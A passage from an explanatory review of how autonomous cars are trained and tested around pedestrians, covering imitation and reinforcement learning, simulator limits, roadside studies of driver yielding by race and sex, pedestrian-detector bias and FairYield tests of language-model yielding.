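The original model also relied on a rule that pushed the car forward after a long standstill. This helps a car finish its route in time, but Gao and colleagues warn that it can be unsafe. It is clearly dangerous if the car has stopped for somebody who is crossing slowly. With the rule switched off, TakeVLA succeeded on 68.2 percent of routes and the original model on 55.5 percent.

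### Training without a human path to copy

Other researchers drop the demonstrations and train on rewards alone. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, use the NAVSIM images but never show their system, ZTRS, which path the driver took. The usual difficulty is that a policy acting at random rarely finds a good plan to learn from. Li and colleagues avoid it by scoring all 16,384 candidate paths for every scene in advance. Training then changes the policy in the direction

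g = Σ_a Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

where Ψ(s, a) is the score of path a in scene s, rescaled so that the average is zero. Paths that score above average become more likely and the others less likely, all in the same step.

The system still relies partly on human driving, because its candidate paths come from clustering the nuPlan recordings. The car uses the score to decide when to make each manoeuvre, but it can only choose from manoeuvres derived from those recordings.

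In ordinary NAVSIM scenes, ZTRS scored 85.3 on the newer version of the score, and the same network trained on human paths scored 86.2. The version trained on human paths was also slightly better at avoiding collisions, with 98.5 against 97.8. ZTRS scored higher on Navhard, a set of 244 difficult recorded scenes and 4,164 synthetic continuations of them, with 45.5 against 41.7 for a comparable model trained on human demonstrations.

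Part of the advantage in difficult scenes comes with slower driving. With a small image network, ZTRS scored 91.8 for avoiding collisions in the synthetic scenes, while two imitation models scored about 80. However, its progress score was only 54.6, compared with 84 and 86 for the imitation models. With a larger image network, ZTRS and the comparable model had almost the same collision scores (91.1 and 91.4). ZTRS also scored higher than that model in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, but the size of the lead is unclear because Li and colleagues give ZTRS an overall score of 28.9 in their text and 32.9 in their table. The other model scored 28.2.

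Their most informative experiment for pedestrian safety varies the reward.

| Reward includes | Total | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 72.0 | 98.6 | 63.3 |
| Safety and progress | 82.4 | 98.4 | 83.8 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 85.3 | 97.8 | 84.1 |

As Li and colleagues added goals, the total score rose by 13 points, but the points lost for collisions also rose, from 1.4 to 2.2. A developer who looked only at the total would choose the version with the most collisions. The evidence on near misses is mixed, because the time-to-collision score rose from 96.3 to 97.8 and then fell to 97.0. The experiment still measures the kind of trade-off a designer makes when setting weights.

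In individual scenes, ZTRS left a cyclist more room than the human driver had, and took a more cautious path around people handling luggage. The researchers selected these scenes, but the examples show that a reward can lead a system to drive more carefully around people than the recorded driver did.

Self-play also needs no recorded scenes to copy. Many copies of a policy drive together in a simulator and learn by trial and error. Li and colleagues cite GigaFlow, Apple's self-play system, as a demonstration that large-scale reinforcement learning can train robust driving from scratch. Such systems receive the positions of objects, the map and the signals directly, so their success is evidence about driving decisions. A car that relies on camera images must also detect the pedestrians in them.

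### Driving among copies and among people

A policy trained only with copies of itself may not drive well around people. Nothing in this training favors one side of the road over the other, and the copies can pass closer together than people would find comfortable because their reactions are predictable to one another. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) measured this effect and tested a remedy in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*.

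They trained policies on 200 nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with copies of the policy controlling up to 43 vehicles at once. A vehicle earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. It earned nothing for keeping its distance or following the rules of the road, and it left the scene if it crashed. The remedy was to add a penalty for departing from human driving:

L = (1 − λ) L_RL + λ D_KL(τ ‖ π)

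Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, τ is a policy trained by imitation on 30 minutes of recordings, and D_KL measures how far the new policy π departs from τ. In the version reported most fully, the weight λ was 0.06.

In the test, each policy drove once among copies of itself and once among vehicles that repeated their recorded human movements.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed drivers | Average distance from the human path |
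|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.0% | 12.0% | 0.31 |
| Self-play only | 4.0% | 24.2% | 1.32 |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 3.0% | 10.1% | 0.54 |

The policy trained by pure self-play collided six times as often among recorded human drivers as among copies of itself. With a penalty for driving unlike people, the collision rate still tripled, but among recorded drivers it was less than half that of pure self-play. The penalty barely affected performance among copies, where both versions reached their goals in about 93 percent of runs. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that the penalty had made the cars anticipate other drivers better and keep more distance.

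The improvement over imitation is smaller in scenes that the policies had not trained on. Among replayed drivers in 10,000 new scenes, the regularised policy collided in 14.7 percent of runs and the imitator in 14.4 percent. However, the regularised policy reached its goal in 76 percent of runs, compared with 44 percent for the imitator.

Only vehicles learned in this experiment. If pedestrians also learned by self-play, they would adapt to the car and might learn to wait whenever it did not slow down. The car would then never be penalized for failing to yield. Such a car could have a perfect record in its own simulator and still be dangerous to a child who has not learned to wait for it. Keeping the simulated pedestrians' behavior close to recordings of real pedestrians, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky did with drivers, would reduce this danger.

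### The imitation gap

Copying also fails when the driver and the car see different things, a problem researchers call the imitation gap. Suppose a van is parked at one end of a crosswalk, and the driver can see through its windows but the car's camera cannot. In one pass out of 100, the driver sees someone behind the van and brakes. In the other 99, he sees that the way is clear and keeps his speed. The camera's image is the same in all 100 passes.

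The most accurate copy of this driver brakes with a probability of 1 percent. If the policy always takes its most likely action, it never brakes. Given what the car can see, it should slow down every time until it has a clear view. The driver never needed to do that, so no demonstration shows it, and more recordings of the same driver would not help.

Reinforcement learning can close the gap, because a policy that passes the van at full speed sometimes hits the person behind it and loses reward. This works only if the simulator includes that person, and a simulator built from the car's own recordings leaves out anyone the sensors never detected.

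Conversely, lidar may detect a pedestrian on an unlit road whom the human driver missed. The recording then shows a person near the road and a driver who did not slow down, and a policy that copies the driver learns to ignore people its sensors detect.

TakeVLA provides some evidence of the gap in practice. Its model has a single front camera, while the program that corrects it has access to the position of everything in the simulation. The average time to collision improved in the first round of training and then hardly changed. Gao and colleagues think this difference in information is the likely reason. They did not test this by giving the model more cameras or the program less information, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

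### What the simulations can show about pedestrians

NAVSIM, the reconstructed scenes of Ren and colleagues, and the two-second reconstructions used for TakeVLA all replay the recorded movements of other road users, regardless of what the simulated car does. A real pedestrian might have avoided some of the simulated collisions by stopping in time. Other dangers never appear, such as a car slowing, which prompts a person to start crossing, and then accelerating again.

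Replay also means that the best-scoring plan is usually to yield to the same people the recorded driver yielded to. If he let a woman cross, she walks across in the simulation, and a plan that does not stop hits her and scores zero. If he did not let her cross, she stands at the kerb for the whole clip, and a plan that stops for her can lose points for progress while it waits.

A reward can therefore pass on the drivers' habits even when the policy is not trained on human paths. In a replay of the invented encounters with groups A and B, stopping would tend to score best for about 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B, the same rates at which the drivers yielded. A policy trained on the score could learn this difference from how the pedestrians move. None of these experiments tested for this effect. A developer could prevent it with simulated pedestrians who cross when a car yields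 to them, or with a reward for yielding to anyone who is waiting.

Near misses are as scarce in the recordings as crashes. The human drivers in the NAVSIM test set score 100 for time to collision. Navhard and HUGSIM add harder situations artificially. The additions to HUGSIM that Li and colleagues describe are other vehicles, many of them driven aggressively, rather than pedestrians.

The test set is also too small to measure injury risk. Its twelve thousand four-second scenes amount to about 13 hours of driving. Even if a policy had no collisions in any of them, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its collision rate would be one in 4,000 scenes, or about one every four and a half hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put fatal accidents in human driving at around one per million hours. The scenes are harder than average driving, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is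 too wide for the benchmark to measure the risk of death.

A collision score is also a poor measure of harm. The score for at-fault collisions does not depend on the speed of impact, and TakeVLA's reward deducts 30 points whether the car brushes a parked vehicle or runs over a person. A policy could therefore improve its score by avoiding several minor scrapes with vehicles while hitting one more pedestrian. Shang and colleagues caution that the NAVSIM score cannot capture every risk in complex traffic.

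Comparisons within one simulator are more trustworthy than the absolute scores, because every version faces the same unrealistic conditions. The experiments reasonably support the claim that combining imitation with rewards avoids more simulated collisions than using either alone. To find out how much pedestrians benefit, researchers would have to report pedestrian encounters separately, including their number, how often the car yielded, how close it came and its speed when it hit someone.

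## Roadside studies of how drivers treat pedestrians

Human drivers set the baseline for any car that learns by copying them, and in the United States they kill thousands of pedestrians a year. The Governors Highway Safety Association's (GHSA) *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) uses early counts from the states to project that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in 2025. That is 7 percent fewer than in 2024 and the third annual fall in a row, but still 5 percent above the pre-pandemic level and, according to Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian Fatalities Drop Again, But More Needs To Be Done* (2026), roughly 70 percent above the 2009 level. Deaths of people inside vehicles have fallen faster than pedestrian deaths since 2021, and GHSA suggests that larger, heavier vehicles are one reason. TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) uses federal data and gives a lower 2025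 figure of 6,529 pedestrian deaths, about 18 percent of all road deaths.

Pedestrian death rates differ by race. Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated car cost as a predictor of driver yielding behaviors for pedestrians*, cite federal figures for 2017 of 2.99 deaths per 100,000 African Americans, 3.99 per 100,000 American Indians and Alaska Natives, and 1.83 per 100,000 white people. Faster roads, poor lighting and the distances people walk could all contribute. To find out whether drivers also treat pedestrians differently by race, researchers counted how often drivers yielded at crosswalks.

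### How often drivers yield

In a staged crossing, a member of the research team walks up to a crosswalk that has no traffic signal, faces the oncoming traffic and waits, while observers record which cars stop. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins used this method in downtown Portland, Oregon, for *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2014). For *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2017), Kahn, McMahon and colleagues tested another Portland crossing before and after the city painted it. In Las Vegas, *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2016) compared a high-income and a low-income neighbourhood, and Coughenour's team followed with a study that included the price of each car.

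| Crossing | Pedestrian's position | Drivers who yielded |
|---|---|---|
| Portland, marked, autumn 2013 | At the kerb | 52% of first cars |
| Portland, unmarked, September 2015 | At the kerb | 3% of first cars |
| The same crossing, marked, June 2016 | At the kerb | 55% of first cars |
| Las Vegas, high-income area, published 2016 | At the kerb | 51.5% of first cars |
| Las Vegas, low-income area, published 2016 | At the kerb | 70.7% of first cars |
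| Las Vegas, two marked crosswalks, June 2016 | One foot or more into the road | 28% of all cars |

The last figure is low partly because it counts every car, so if four cars pass and the fifth stops, the rate for that crossing is 20 percent. But the Nevada pedestrians had already stepped off the kerb, and Nevada law requires drivers to yield to anyone in a crosswalk on their half of the road. In Portland the pedestrians stayed on the kerb, and Oregon law requires drivers to stop only after someone steps into the crosswalk. Goddard and colleagues therefore describe their experiment as a test of courtesy, not of compliance with the law.

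The markings made a far larger difference than any characteristic of the pedestrian. Before the city painted the second Portland crossing, every car released by the previous traffic light drove past the pedestrian in 81 percent of trials. After the city added stripes, signs and a stop line, a car stopped in 97 percent of trials. A policy trained on recordings from the unmarked crossing would have few examples of drivers stopping for somebody at the kerb.

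None of these experiments measured speeding or full stops at stop signs. Yielding rates don't show how often drivers do either, because a driver may speed between crosswalks and still stop at each one.

### Race in the Portland experiments

Goddard and colleagues recruited three Black and three white men in their twenties, matched for height and build, and dressed them all in grey shirts and khaki trousers. Each man crossed a two-lane, one-way street in the middle of a block 15 times. The men took turns, stepping up to the kerb as the first cars from the previous traffic light came within about 90 metres. Two trials had missing data, which left 88 trials and 168 drivers. Goddard and colleagues count 173 drivers in the version published in 2015.

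On average, 2.02 cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a white man. Black men waited 32 percent longer, 9.79 seconds compared with 7.40. The first driver to arrive stopped in 56 percent of trials with white men and 49 percent with Black men, a gap that chance could easily produce. The difference was larger among the drivers behind. Black men had to wait for two or more cars in 45 percent of trials, and white men in 22 percent. The researchers suggest that drivers who see the car ahead fail to stop may take it as a reason not to stop either.

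Because the men alternated, dressed alike and followed the same script, differences in traffic or behaviour are unlikely to explain the gap. But there were only six men. The statistical tests treat the 88 trials as independent, but if drivers found one man easier to overlook, this would bias all 15 of his crossings in the same direction.

Kahn and colleagues recruited 12 pedestrians, both men and women, for each phase of their experiment. So few drivers stopped at the unmarked crossing that the researchers could hardly have detected a racial difference there. At the marked crossing, the first car stopped for white pedestrians in 59 percent of trials and for Black pedestrians in 49 percent. It stopped for women in 61 percent and for men in 51 percent. Both gaps only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only one Black woman completed the trials. Unlike the 2014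 experiment, this one found no overall racial difference in waiting time or in the number of cars that passed. Both experiments found some evidence that drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, but the 2014 finding that twice as many cars passed them is a poor guide to what a Black pedestrian would experience elsewhere.

The clearest racial difference at the marked crossing was in where cars stopped. The stop line was about three metres before the intersection. Drivers stopped beyond it in 71 percent of trials with Black men, compared with 48 percent of those with white men and 45 percent of those with white women. A driver could cross the line and still leave the crosswalk clear, but a policy trained to match recorded paths would directly learn the racial difference in where drivers stopped.

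NITC, the research centre that funded both Portland projects, reports that researchers have replicated the first study elsewhere and that Seattle's transportation department set out to make its own comparison.

### Race, sex and car value in Las Vegas

In the first Las Vegas study, a Black woman and a white woman made about 130 crossings in total. At the high-income crosswalk, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, drivers stopped for the Black woman 55 percent of the time while she waited at the kerb, slightly more than the 47 percent for the white woman. But once the women were in the road, at least one car drove through the crosswalk in 20.6 percent of the Black woman's crossings and 2.9 percent of the white woman's. Those percentages are consistent with 7 of 34 crossings and 1 of 34. At the low-income crosswalk, there was no significant difference between the women at the kerb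 or in the road.

This result would matter a great deal if it were confirmed, because driving through a crosswalk while someone is in it is much more dangerous than making them wait to cross. But the gap amounts to about six crossings. The experiment also used only one woman of each race, so it cannot separate the effect of race from other differences between the two women. The comparison between neighbourhoods has a similar problem, because the speed limit was 45 mph on the high-income road and 35 mph on the other.

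Coughenour and colleagues then used a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man and a white man as pedestrians, and estimated the value of all 461 passing cars from video. Drivers yielded to white pedestrians 31 percent of the time and to Black pedestrians 25 percent, and to women 31 percent and men 24 percent. Neither gap was significant in a model that accounted for car value and for the tendency of cars at the same crossing to behave alike. In that model, the odds of yielding were 1.06 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 1.80), so the true difference could be large in either direction. Recording problems also left no usable video of the Black man at one of the two crosswalks.

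Car value was the only significant predictor of yielding, and each additional $1,000 reduced the odds by about 3 percent. A $10,000 increase lowers the odds by about 26 percent, which would reduce a yielding rate of 28 percent to roughly 22 percent. The wider evidence is mixed. Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, cite a 2023 study by Greitemeyer that found no significant link between a vehicle's status and yielding. If the link is real, a company that collects demonstrations from owners of expensive cars may record less yielding than is typical.

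### Two intersections in Austin

Haddad and colleagues watched ordinary pedestrians instead of staging crossings. Between April and June 2024, they recorded 1,296 hours of video at two intersections with traffic signals in Austin, Texas, one beside a highway and one on the University of Texas campus. Both have slip lanes, where drivers turning right leave the main junction and must judge for themselves when to yield. Research assistants reviewed the footage by hand and logged 20,995 crossings, including 3,124 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle interacted.

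The assistants recorded each pedestrian's apparent sex and age, skin tone in three bands, and visible signs of housing insecurity, such as a shopping cart full of belongings. They also noted whether the person crossed lawfully. After the researchers removed incomplete and unclear records, 2,767 interactions remained. Drivers failed to yield in 368 of them, or 13.3 percent.

People who look different may also cross differently. To allow for this, the researchers modelled the probability that a driver fails to yield as

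P = e^(β·x) / (1 + e^(β·x))

where x describes the encounter, including whether the pedestrian crossed lawfully, and β gives the weight of each feature. They then used the model to predict the failure rate if everyone in the sample had a given feature, and again if nobody had it. The last column of the table shows the relative difference between the two predictions.

| Pedestrian | Failure to yield, raw rates | Increase after adjustment |
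|---|---|---|
| Male, compared with female | 14.0% and 12.0% | 21.9% |
| Brown or Black, compared with white | 16.2% or 16.9%, and 12.5% | 22.1% |
| Over 40, compared with younger adults | 23.2% and 11.5% | 84.7% |
| Visible signs of housing insecurity, compared with none | 39.7% and 12.7% | 112.6% |
| Crossing unlawfully, compared with lawfully | 34.8% and 12.4% | 150.0% |

An increase of 22 percent modestly raises a failure rate of 12 percent, to about 15 percent, but the effects combine. For a young white woman who crosses alone and lawfully in the afternoon, the model predicts that 8.4 percent of drivers in private vehicles fail to yield. The published coefficients give 13 percent for a young Black man in the same situation and 46 percent for a Black man over 40 with visible signs of housing insecurity. The last figure is a large extrapolation, because the sample includes only about 58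 interactions with anyone who appeared unhoused, and drivers failed to yield in about 23 of them.

The data contained few failures to yield, so Haddad and colleagues kept effects in the model if they were significant at the 85 percent confidence level. All the effects in the table also meet the usual 95 percent level, but those for sex and skin tone do so only narrowly, and the researchers had tried many versions of the model. The result for age conflicts with most of the earlier studies they review, which found that age had no significant effect.

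The adjustment accounts for whether a person crossed lawfully, but not for walking speed or gestures, which the team did not record. The researchers suspect that drivers lose patience with older people who walk slowly. If so, drivers might treat anyone who walked at that pace the same way. The assistants also judged age and skin tone by eye, from a distance. The Austin study is therefore better evidence of which pedestrians drivers yield to less in ordinary traffic than of whether appearance is the cause. Staged crossings provide stronger evidence about the cause, but only for the few people who took part.

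Most of these findings on race also come from a handful of crossings in Portland, Las Vegas and Austin. Haddad and colleagues cite one study that covered more sites, in which Schneider and others observed 364 encounters at 20 intersections in Wisconsin and also found that drivers yielded less to Black pedestrians. The evidence on sex comes from more countries, with studies in England, Turkey, Bangladesh and Thailand finding that drivers yielded more to women.

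### From footage to a trained car

Chandra Bhat, who leads the Texas project, expects a driverless car trained on the Austin video to yield less to men, to people with darker skin and to people who look unhoused. *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) quotes him as saying that it "would replicate what we're seeing now". Only tests of trained models can check this prediction. His team has not reported training a driving policy on the footage, which came from fixed roadside cameras rather than a car.

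As with the invented groups A and B, the result would also depend on whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. Drivers in Austin yielded more than half the time to every group in the table, including people who appeared unhoused, so a policy that learned from them and always took the most likely action could yield to everyone. If it learned the first-car rates from the marked Portland crossing instead, it could stop for every white pedestrian and no Black pedestrians.

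## Tests of models for unequal treatment of pedestrians

A car that drives past a waiting pedestrian may have detected her and not yielded, as Bhat predicts for a car trained on the Austin video, or it may never have detected her. The two failures look the same to the pedestrian but need different remedies, and researchers test for them separately. They test detection with labelled photographs, and they test yielding by giving a model a scene and asking whether the car should stop.

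### Failing to detect a person

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight published detectors on 8,311 street images from four driving datasets. Four of the detectors find many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. Two annotators labelled clearly visible people as male or female and as adult or child. One dataset already had labels for light and dark skin. The researchers then compared the groups' miss rates,

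miss rate = missed / (missed + detected).

A person counted as detected if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Light-skinned people missed | Dark-skinned people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 26.9% | 53.0% | 8.1% | 38.8% |
| RetinaNet | 20.9% | 48.9% | 10.8% | 38.8% |
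| Average of the other six | 27.9% | 45.1% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Average of all eight | 26.9% | 46.6% | 31.1% | 38.6% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of almost 20 percentage points. The main reason is probably size, since children take up fewer pixels and the people the detectors missed tended to have small boxes. The scoring may add to the gap. If a detector places its box 8 pixels too far to one side, a box 40 pixels wide still counts as a detection (32/48, or 0.67), but a box 20 pixels wide does not (12/28, or 0.43). The detectors may therefore have drawn a badly placed box for some of the children counted as missed, which is less dangerous than drawing none.

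The skin-tone gap of 7.5 points came almost entirely from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Across the other six, it was 0.2 points. Those two also accounted for the growth in the average gap from 7.1 points by day to 9.7 at night. At night, the other six missed light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people. The night-time percentages are consistent with a sample of only 116 dark-skinned pedestrians.

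The King's College London press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) extended the findings to commercial cars. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, said carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their cars have the same problems. Gizmodo noted that the study did not test the exact software in cars on the road, and that Cruise, Waymo and Tesla did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

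The press release also blamed training images that show too few dark-skinned people. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the labelled part of BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, has more than three times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned people. But Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they used pre-trained detectors and did not retrain any on balanced images.

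The researchers later revised the study and published it in 2025 under a new title, *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the new results, YOLOX misses 4.2 percent of light-skinned and 3.5 percent of dark-skinned people in dry weather. The average skin-tone gap is below one percentage point at every level of image contrast, in rain and in dry weather. The gap between adults and children is still about 20 points, and it remained when the researchers cut the number of adults in the test to a fifth. These results no longer support the headline about skin tone, but they still support the one about children. The researchers also warn that detectors are more likely to overlook women. In the 2023 figures, that gap appeared mainly at night, when the detectors missed 40.1 percent of women and 36.6 percent of men.

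### Newer detectors

Other studies of skin tone also disagree. Futurism's *Pedestrian Problem* reports Georgia Tech research in which accuracy was 5 percent lower for pedestrians with darker skin, even after the researchers controlled for time of day. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, found that such a result can depend on which images the researchers choose. They tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on FACET, a collection of photographs with skin-tone labels. DETR did best on people with the lightest skin and worst on those with the darkest. When they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, it detected darker-skinned people more reliably than lighter-skinned people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a newer detector, YOLO11, on FACET and also found better performance for darker skin.

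Photographs of different people differ in clothing, background and distance as well as skin tone. Pathiraja and colleagues therefore repeated their test in the CARLA simulator, where they could choose the pedestrians and the weather. Skin tone and gender made little difference there, although the test included only one simulated person for each skin tone. DETR still did worse on pedestrians with small bodies. This gap disappeared for pedestrians close to the car, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, so it may not stop in time if it recognises a child only at close range.

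A pedestrian's posture also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. On average, the detectors missed people whose legs were straight and together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in a walking pose. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than those facing the car, and 6.3 points more often than those facing away. When something hid a person's ankles, knees or hips, the miss rate rose by about 21 points. These groups include many of the people a car most needs to detect, such as those standing at the kerb, crossing in front of the car or stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

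All of these tests score single images. A moving car gets many images of the same person and may detect her in a later one, and a car with lidar has another way to detect her. The miss rates are therefore much higher than the share of pedestrians a complete system would miss. They are more useful for showing which people are harder to detect.

### Detecting a person and driving on

Some researchers use general-purpose language models and vision-language models to make driving decisions because these models have a lot of everyday knowledge. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models yield equally to different pedestrians. Its benchmark, FairYield, starts with 23,812 images, each with one labelled pedestrian, from three driving datasets.

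To test the language models, the researchers picked 3,346 images in which a pedestrian near the car was about to cross, and checked in the following frames that the person did. The vision-language model Qwen-3-VL described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers removed every mention of gender and discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes. They then added details about the pedestrian, such as gender, religion or disability, and compared each model's decisions. The rest of the text stayed the same, so any difference comes from the added details.

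| Language model | Median stopping rate | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 61% for women, 92% with no gender given, 10% for a paralysed person |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for a paralysed person, at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men, lower for some ages and disabilities |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | About half a point between some religions |

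For Qwen-3, the gap between 61 and 92 percent is about 980 of the 3,157 scenes. Part of the gap could come from adding any description at all, since the version that doesn't mention gender is shorter. But Qwen-3 also stopped significantly less often for women than for men, and both of those versions add a description. The 10 percent rate for a paralysed person may partly reflect confusion, because the same text can also say the person is walking, but a car that drove on for that reason would still be dangerous.

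Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o stopped in almost every scene, which is encouraging, but a model that always answered "yes" would get the same result. Every scene shows someone about to cross, so the test does not measure whether a model also stops when it has no need to. Less obvious scenes might produce larger differences between groups. GPT-4o's gap of half a percentage point amounts to about 16 scenes, which can be statistically significant and still matter far less than Qwen-3's gap.

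### The self-consistency test

Photographs of the same street that differ only in the pedestrian are hard to find, so Yoldas and colleagues used what they call a self-consistency test on vision-language models. They asked each model whether the person intended to cross, and whether the car had to stop for the person to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked separately whether the car should stop, and what the person's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were. A consistent model would always answer that the car should stop.

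| Vision-language model | Median stopping rate | Differences by the model's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | 15% | 20% for Black people, 10% for white people |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | 7% for the lightest skin, 0% for dark skin |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | 50% for people it labelled Indian, below 4% for most other groups |

The low stopping rates are more alarming than the differences between groups, because none of these models could safely decide whether to stop for any pedestrian. In the median group, even the best model decided not to stop in 70 percent of the scenes where it had just judged that stopping was necessary.

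The differences are harder to interpret than those in the text test. The groups come from the model's guesses, so the results show that a model stops more often for people it labels as women, who may not be women. The guess may also depend on the surroundings. If a model tends to label people in busy streets as Indian and also tends to stop in busy streets, it will stop more often for people it labels as Indian even if ethnicity has no effect on the decision. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that scene context may influence this test and that it is less robust than the text test. They left out GPT-4o because it refused to guess personal characteristics, a safeguard that also prevents this kind of audit.

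The results only partly support the suggestion in the study's title that the models inherited their biases from human drivers. Qwen-2.5-VL's preference for lighter skin resembles the racial gap in some American roadside studies, but SPHINX had the opposite preference. Drivers in several countries yield more to women, as Qwen-3-VL did, whereas Qwen-3 yielded less to them. The models may have picked up some of these associations from text and images unrelated to driving. FairYield measures the differences but does not trace their source.

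The benchmark also differs from real driving. Apart from GPT-4o, the models have only 7 to 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, partly because larger models are hard to run inside a vehicle. The researchers used general models without extra training for driving, and gave them one still image or a short text. They took the more probable answer as the decision, so a 51% probability of stopping counted the same as certainty. As in the example of groups A and B, this can turn a slight difference in probability into a large difference in stopping rates. A driving policy, by contrast, makes a new plan several times a second and can slow down gradually when it is uncertain.

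FairYield's results are a good reason to test a driving system built on such a model, but these limits make them a poor estimate of how that system would behave. The same method would work on a complete driving policy. A developer could run a simulated crossing many times, changing only the pedestrian's appearance, and record how often the car yields, how early it brakes and how close it comes to the pedestrian.

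### What the policy can tell from its inputs

Whether a policy can learn to yield unequally depends on its inputs. The planner in *Urban Driver*, for example, receives only a few attributes of each pedestrian, so its input is the same for two adults who stand in the same place and move in the same way, whatever their skin tone or religion. It therefore cannot learn to yield less to one of them, even if drivers in the recordings did.

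Such an input still carries some information about people. Box size can distinguish a child from an adult, a slow walk may indicate old age, and the map can reveal the neighbourhood. The interface also doesn't correct unequal detection, because the planner receives no box for a child the detector misses and so can't yield to that child.

An end-to-end model that works from raw video has access to much more information, including the worn clothing that Wolman mentions among the signs of housing insecurity in Austin. If drivers in the training data yielded less to people with these signs, a policy could lower its prediction error by learning the pattern, even without a category for homelessness. An end-to-end model also makes the two failures harder to tell apart, because there is no list of detected people to check unless the network can report objects on request, as Tesla's can.

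A system that turns images into text and then decides from the text falls between these designs. The text could in principle leave out personal characteristics, but Qwen-3-VL mentioned the pedestrian's gender in 258 of the descriptions for FairYield without being asked. A general-purpose model may also be biased before any driving data is added, so selecting only recordings of courteous drivers might not remove the bias.

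### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for unequal detection is to give rare groups more weight. The Georgia Tech team recommended both adding images of dark-skinned pedestrians and placing more weight on detecting them, according to Futurism. To make G groups count equally, a developer can multiply the loss on each example by

w_g = N / (G × n_g)

where N is the number of examples and n_g is the number in group g. If training images had the same mix as those of Li and colleagues, with 591 children and 19,524 adults, each child would get a weight of 17.0 and each adult 0.5. The network might then memorise those few children instead of learning to recognise others, so collecting more images is safer, though it costs more. Neither approach adds pixels to a small, distant figure. A sharper camera would, but it gives the car's computer more data to process.

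Extra training can also narrow one gap and widen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues took a small general version of YOLOv12 and trained it further on pictures of pedestrians. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a person's left ankle raised the miss rate by 32.7 points before the extra training and by 20.9 points after it. But the gap between people seen from the side and those seen from behind grew from 3.7 points to 7.9.

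Changing the confidence threshold can adjust the gap. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the car ignores boxes that score below the threshold. For the large version of YOLOv12, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25 reduced the overall miss rate from 51.3 to 18.9 percent and the extra misses for people standing with their legs together from 15.7 to 12.1 percentage points. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, and Pathiraja and colleagues warn that braking suddenly for a pedestrian who is not there can cause an accident.

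A developer could mask personal characteristics before the model makes its decision, to reduce unequal yielding. Yoldas and colleagues propose this, along with steering the model's internal activity away from the bias, but they did not test either remedy. Their results suggest that masking gender would help with Qwen-3, which stopped most often when the text gave no gender, but Mistral stopped less often without that information. Masking is also much harder in video, where clothing, hair and gait remain visible after the software blurs a face.

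Masking everything would remove some information that protects people. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a system that estimates a pedestrian's age and adapts the car's driving to it. Across 112 simulated scenarios, it reduced conflicts with children by 60 percent and with older people by 54.5 percent, compared with driving the same way for everyone. The counts may be small, since those percentages would fit falls from 10 conflicts to 4 and from 11 to 5. Adapting to age is a sound idea because a child is more likely to run into the road and an older person may need longer to cross. However, the system could mistake a tall child for an adult and give her less room. A developer can limit that risk by using age only to add caution to a standard that is already safe for everyone.

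An equal-yield constraint works on the outcome instead of the input. Training would keep the difference in yielding between groups below a limit δ in similar encounters:

| P(yield | A) − P(yield | B) | ≤ δ

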